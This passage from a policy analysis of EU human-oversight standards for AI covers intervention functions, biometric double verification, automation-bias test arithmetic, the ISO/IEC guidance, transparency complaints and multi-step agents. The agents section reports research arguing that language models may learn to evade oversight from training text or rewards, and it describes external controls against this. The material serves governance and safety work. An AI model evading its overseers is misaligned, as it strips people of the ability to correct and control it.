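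The heading doesn't specify who has to test what. The provider could try out the interface with nurses before the sale, or the hospital could occasionally insert known errors into the ranking to see whether its staff catch them. The tests could also vary in rigour, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. The draft covers awareness and testing together in less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure.

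Clause 5.6 covers support for interpreting outputs and training material for designated persons. An explanation on the screen is of little use to someone who has never learned to read it. In the emergency department, the system might show that it ranked a patient low mainly because of a normal temperature, and the training material might explain that older patients with sepsis do not always have a fever. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for mechanisms that guide the overseer in deciding "if, when and how to intervene". For that, the overseer needs to know when to distrust an output as well as how to interpret it.

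### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

Clause 5.7 sets functional requirements for four ways of intervening. The definitions are not public, but the words have fairly clear everyday meanings, and each would call for something different in the design:

- **Disregard:** the nurse ignores the ranking and treats patients in another order. The system must not prevent this, for example by refusing to open a patient's record out of turn.
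- **Override:** the nurse replaces the rank with her own. The system has to accept the new rank and not change it back at the next update.
- **Reverse:** the system has already sent a patient to the minor injuries clinic, and the nurse calls the patient back. For this she needs a record of what happened and a way to undo it.
- **Safe state transition:** the nurse stops the system. A frozen screen with an old ranking could mislead staff, so the safe state might be a blank screen and a printed list in order of arrival.

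Article 14 also lets overseers decide not to use the system in a particular situation. The standard has no separate heading for this power, though the general subclause or the one on disregarding outputs may cover it.

These are probably the easiest parts of the draft for an assessor to check. The assessor can press the stop button and see what happens, or enter a new rank and wait for the next update. It is harder to establish whether a nurse would dare to use the functions, because that depends on her training and on how the hospital treats staff who contradict the system.

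### Remote biometric identification

Clause 5.8 is the only one devoted to a particular kind of system and takes up about two pages. The request expressly allows standards to deal with specific uses in the biometrics part of Annex III.

The first heading is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Presumably the system must withhold a match, or block any action based on it, until the reviewers have confirmed it. This would be a much stronger safeguard than telling the deployer to have two people check. It would also fit the wording of Article 14, which requires the oversight measures to ensure that the deployer does not act on an unverified match.

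Other headings cover the review process and its interface, the reviewers' independence and competence, and documentation. Independence matters because Article 14 requires the two people to verify the match separately. Suppose each reviewer accepts one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. To prevent this, a system could hide the first answer until the second reviewer has decided. Two colleagues looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake, so the real rate will usually lie between these figures.

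According to the recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the reviewers can come from the same entity or different ones, and one of them can be the person operating the system.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification, so the rule may not apply where mistakes have the most serious consequences. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems. A provider that sells to both private companies and police forces may need a system in which the two-person check can be switched on or off, depending on the customer and the country. The draft's headings do not show whether it covers this.

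### Documentation

Clause 6 divides the paperwork between the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, and the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. Article 13 already requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures. VDE expected the standard to add the competence the deployer's designated persons need. For the emergency department, useful instructions would also give the reaction times and the number of alerts one nurse can handle. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to contain an assessment of the oversight measures, and the calculation behind those figures would belong there.

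### The international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105

SC 42 is preparing its own document on the subject, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to its scope, it covers how people control and monitor AI systems, for all types of organisation and throughout a system's life cycle. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical specification on making AI systems controllable. TS 8200 covers how to observe a system's state and move it to another, how control passes between system and person, the resources this takes, and how to verify all of it. These subjects are close to the reaction times and safe states in prEN 18229-3, and JTC 21 could have drawn on them. Whether it did is not public, since the contents list shows only that the draft has normative references and a bibliography.

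ISO/IEC 42105 cannot replace the European standard because, as its title says, it is guidance. A provider can follow it selectively, and an assessor has no requirements to check the provider against, so it fails the JRC's test for a presumption of conformity. It also has difficulty meeting the Commission's condition that international texts fit the Act, because it addresses every kind of organisation, while Article 14 covers what a provider must do before the sale.

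The project began in August 2023, according to the German record of the ISO/IEC document. ISO/IEC put the draft to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. The German record lists no version later than the November 2025 draft.

There is no sign that CEN and CENELEC are adopting ISO/IEC 42105. The German record lists only the SC 42 working group as responsible, whereas the entry for CEN's prEN 18229-3 lists working group 4 of JTC 21. BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is numbered BS ISO/IEC 42105, without the "EN" that would mark a European standard. CEN and CENELEC could still adopt the text after publication, as guidance alongside their own requirements.

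For logging, adamleonsmith's *AI regulation, standards and reality* describes a deliberate division of work in which the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one ties it to the AI Act. For oversight, however, JTC 21 seems to have written the technical content itself. A company that sells worldwide may therefore have to reconcile two documents on oversight with different structures and possibly different terms.

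The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, offers practical recommendations on Article 14 for use until the harmonised standard is ready. The edition of 10 December 2025 still uses the draft's old number, prEN 18229-1.

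## Whether the requirements are concrete enough to use and check

In 2024 the JRC said that standards for the AI Act should state explicitly which criteria providers must apply when they carry out a requirement and which criteria apply to assessing the result. It warned that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they are "overly abstract or open".

For human oversight, the JRC wants clear requirements on how providers select, implement and test measures, but it does not expect a list of measures for every system. The standard should also name the criteria for testing whether the measures reduce risk, involving people in the tests where necessary. For transparency, the information given to deployers should be comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable. An assessor can confirm that a document states an accuracy rate by reading it, but has to ask some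 recruiters to find out whether they understand that rate.

JRC found that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. A hiring tool that overlooks good older applicants may do an employer little harm if enough other people apply, but the applicants it overlooks still miss out on the job. JRC also found that international standards focus more on organisations than on products, and that the existing ones did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

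The Commission has a checklist for deciding whether to cite a standard. The European Commission described it in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Three of the criteria matter particularly here:

- The text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
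- Requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of an economic operator.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft standards for the Act. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The reply does not link these problems to particular drafts. JTC 21 has since narrowed the scope of the trustworthiness framework and divided it, so the findings may not apply to the current texts on transparency and oversight.

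### General methods and sector-specific thresholds

Critics of general standards doubt that a text for every sector can be concrete. It can tell a provider to identify a risk, choose a measure and record the reasons, but the provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. That decision involves values as well as engineering. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, her letter opening an inquiry into the AI standards, that CEN and CENELEC face "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. Companies will make any of these choices that the committee leaves open.

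In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) accept that a general standard cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that the general standard specify the methods, the duties and the form of the evidence, and that sector-specific standards set the thresholds. For example, the general standard could define how to test whether a system's confidence estimates are reliable. A clinical standard would then require a minimum detection rate for emergency triage and reliable estimates for each demographic group, while a railway standard would use the same test with different limits.

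Many requirements in the general layer would be easy to check without a threshold. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring interfaces that let operators inspect the main factors in a decision, override the output and record what they did. For remote biometric identification, the logs would have to show the threshold applied and who verified the match. Because an AI system may produce different outputs from the same input, they also suggest that testers fix the software versions and random settings, then vary the conditions and report how much the measured properties change. Another laboratory could repeat this test even if its outputs were not identical.

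Bisconti takes part in JTC 21 and so has a stake in the approach, but the division of labour is sensible. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody writing the second layer. For products in Annex I, the additional standardisation documents that the Commission must request could contain thresholds. For Annex III uses such as recruitment, the Commission's request no longer includes sector-specific oversight requirements. A company selling a hiring tool could therefore have a good method for measuring missed applicants but no threshold to meet.

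When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, in which the provider starts with limited use and monitors for early signs of harm. This limits how many people a badly chosen threshold affects, but it does not settle how many applicants can be wrongly rejected before the release should stop.

### What the law should decide

Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) argue in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* that legislators must decide whether people have to oversee a system and how strict that duty is, because these choices affect fundamental rights. A technical standard may then add detail or make the duty stricter, but may not weaken it. They also leave it to legislators and courts to balance the rights of providers, deployers and affected people.

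Some of the Act's oversight rules, such as those on the stop function and the two-person check for biometric identification, leave little to interpretation, so a committee can translate them into technical requirements fairly directly. More of the rules depend on risk, context or proportionality. A standard can add the most to these rules, but a technical committee is also most likely to end up making policy when it specifies them. Ho-Dac and Martinez would have preferred the Act itself to be stricter in the most sensitive cases. They suggest, for instance, that a person should verify the decision by default whenever a high-risk system could harm someone's physical or mental integrity.

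A standard could also help with human oversight, which the Act never defines. Ho-Dac and Martinez identify three parts of it: understanding the system, monitoring it and intervening in it. A standard could turn these into a definition that companies use worldwide, and require that systems be designed so they cannot ignore a human command. The drawbacks are that experts negotiate the text in private, companies may choose not to follow it, and readers usually have to pay for it.

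They want standards to set criteria for overseers' training, experience and aptitude, which may be hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist because it calls for requirements on the product. A clause requiring a hospital's reviewers to have two years' experience, for example, would be a requirement on the hospital's staff. JTC 21 could instead require the provider to state in the instructions for use what experience reviewers need. An assessor could check that statement before the sale, although only the hospital could make sure its staff had that experience.

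### What a test of automation bias would prove

For automation bias, Ho-Dac and Martinez suggest that a standard could explain when the bias occurs, require training on it and perhaps have the interface display a warning. An assessor can easily check for a training course or a warning, but JRC's criteria call for testing whether such measures work.

The definition of automation bias affects what to test. Ho-Dac and Martinez point out that an ISO technical report on bias defines it more broadly than the Act does, to include a tendency to ignore correct information from other sources. To cover that tendency, a test in an emergency department would have to include patients whose symptoms visibly contradict the system's ranking.

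In a hypothetical test, 20 nurses each review 50 of a system's patient rankings, five of which are wrong. They correct 80 of the 100 wrong rankings but also change 45 of the 900 correct ones to wrong ones. Another group ranks the 100 wrongly ranked patients without seeing the system's output and makes 10 mistakes. This suggests that the system's influence caused about half of the 20 errors the first group missed and the rest were ordinary mistakes, so attributing all 20 to automation bias would exaggerate it.

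Suppose the nurses catch 80% of the system's errors in the test, which seems enough to pass. Once the hospital uses the system, it is wrong in only 2% of cases, and the nurses perform exactly as they did in the test.

| Per 1,000 patients | Test, 10% wrong | Hospital, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings from the system | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong rankings that nurses correct | 80 | 16 |
| Correct rankings that nurses make wrong | 45 | 49 |
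| Wrong rankings after review | 65 | 53 |

The nurses reduce the number of wrong rankings from 100 to 65 in the test but increase it from 20 to 53 in the hospital, where they correct 16 errors and make 49 new ones. Their oversight in the hospital may still prevent more harm than it causes if the system's errors leave seriously ill patients waiting and the nurses' errors mostly move people up unnecessarily. For that to be true, a system error must do more than about three times as much harm as a nurse's error (49 / 16 ≈ 3.06).

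Ho-Dac and Martinez mention one such method for deciding how much human intervention is appropriate. It weights the costs of bad decisions and the benefits of good ones by the probability that the person or the system will make them. A general standard could require providers to report both error rates, use a comparison group and justify how they weigh the errors. A sector-specific standard would need to set the weights for emergency care.

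Even a well-designed test covers only the interface, training and workload that the provider tested. Nurses who know they are being tested may pay closer attention, and they may become less careful when errors are rare. A clause as short as 5.5 of prEN 18229-3 could still require providers to write a test procedure and repeat the test with deployers after the sale.

### Agents that act in many steps

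An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, using other software such as email and databases, with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. Its overseer has to supervise a series of actions, some of which affect people before anyone has looked at the result.

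Nannini and colleagues, several of whom take part in standards work, describe two ways a language model may learn to evade oversight. Its training text may contain many examples of people, organisations or AI systems evading oversight. Later training by trial and error may also reward evasion, whether or not the developer intended this. In either case, instructing the model to obey its overseer does not guarantee that it will.

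They therefore want controls outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have access only to the function for reading them, so that it cannot send or delete anything, regardless of its instructions. This requirement is concrete because an assessor can try to make the agent send an email and check whether the software blocks it.

Reviewing an agent's action afterwards is not enough if the action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable. Nannini and colleagues recommend confirmation before such actions, a way to undo actions where possible, and limits on the agent's autonomy that the deployer can adjust. While one action awaits approval, the agent could continue with others that do not depend on it.

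Limiting which actions need human approval gives reviewers more time for each. In a hypothetical case, a recruitment agent handles 300 applications a day and takes five actions on each. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds on each action would need more than eight hours to approve them all. Approving only the 240 rejections, at a full minute each, would take four hours, but this arrangement depends on the provider correctly identifying which actions are serious.

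Agents can also change after the assessment. Nannini and colleagues distinguish between planned adaptation (such as choosing from a documented set of tools), continued learning, and unplanned drift, in which the agent's memory or new combinations of tools gradually alter its behaviour. They conclude that a high-risk agent does not meet the Act's requirements if the provider cannot trace its drift. They want at least regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and a reassessment when its behaviour moves too far from the original. But they acknowledge that researchers do not yet have established methods for evaluating systems of several agents. A standard could require the snapshots now, but a common limit on drift would be much harder to justify.

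The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, is more pessimistic. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They also think the standards address the problems only in part. They differ from The Future Society mainly in emphasis, arguing that providers can already derive many of the necessary controls from the Act.

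Neither view settles whether the current oversight draft is adequate. The paper dates from April 2026 and uses working documents from January, when oversight was still in Part 1. Because those documents were confidential, the paper infers from the Act what a standard would have to cover and does not cite the draft's clauses. In the August draft of Part 3, none of the main headings in clause 5 mentions agents. The three categories of measure could apply to agents, but none is specifically for approval before an irreversible action. The international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, is no substitute because, according to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes a single system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer.

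### Who can read the text

Outsiders need to read the requirements to judge whether they are concrete enough. They can buy the oversight draft, but the committee's working documents and minutes are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman about this confidentiality in July 2025. It also objected that the affiliations of JTC 21's experts were secret and that large technology companies had too much influence. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

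The legal argument depends on the Court of Justice's judgment of March 2024 in case C-588/21 P, which favoured disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission argued that this reasoning applies only to standards cited in the Official Journal, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. It said it must refuse requests for drafts, minutes and experts' contributions because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

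The Commission added that anyone can review and comment on a draft during the public enquiry. It said it had no records of the experts' affiliations, but cited a survey launched in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey does not settle the complaint about influence, because a company with several full-time specialists can do far more drafting than a volunteer who attends occasional meetings.

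European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. It had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission therefore relied on its own interpretation when it refused to release them.

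European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. The Commission's February reply predates this request.

On the Commission's reading, the public can request EN 18286 now that the Official Journal has cited it, but can't yet request the drafts on transparency and human oversight. The right to request those standards would begin only when they are cited and already carry a presumption of conformity. Parliament or a member state could still object formally then, and the Commission could restrict or withdraw the citation. Critics who want to change the text before it takes effect have to use the enquiry, which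 may be their last opportunity if JTC 21 skips the formal vote under the accelerated procedure.
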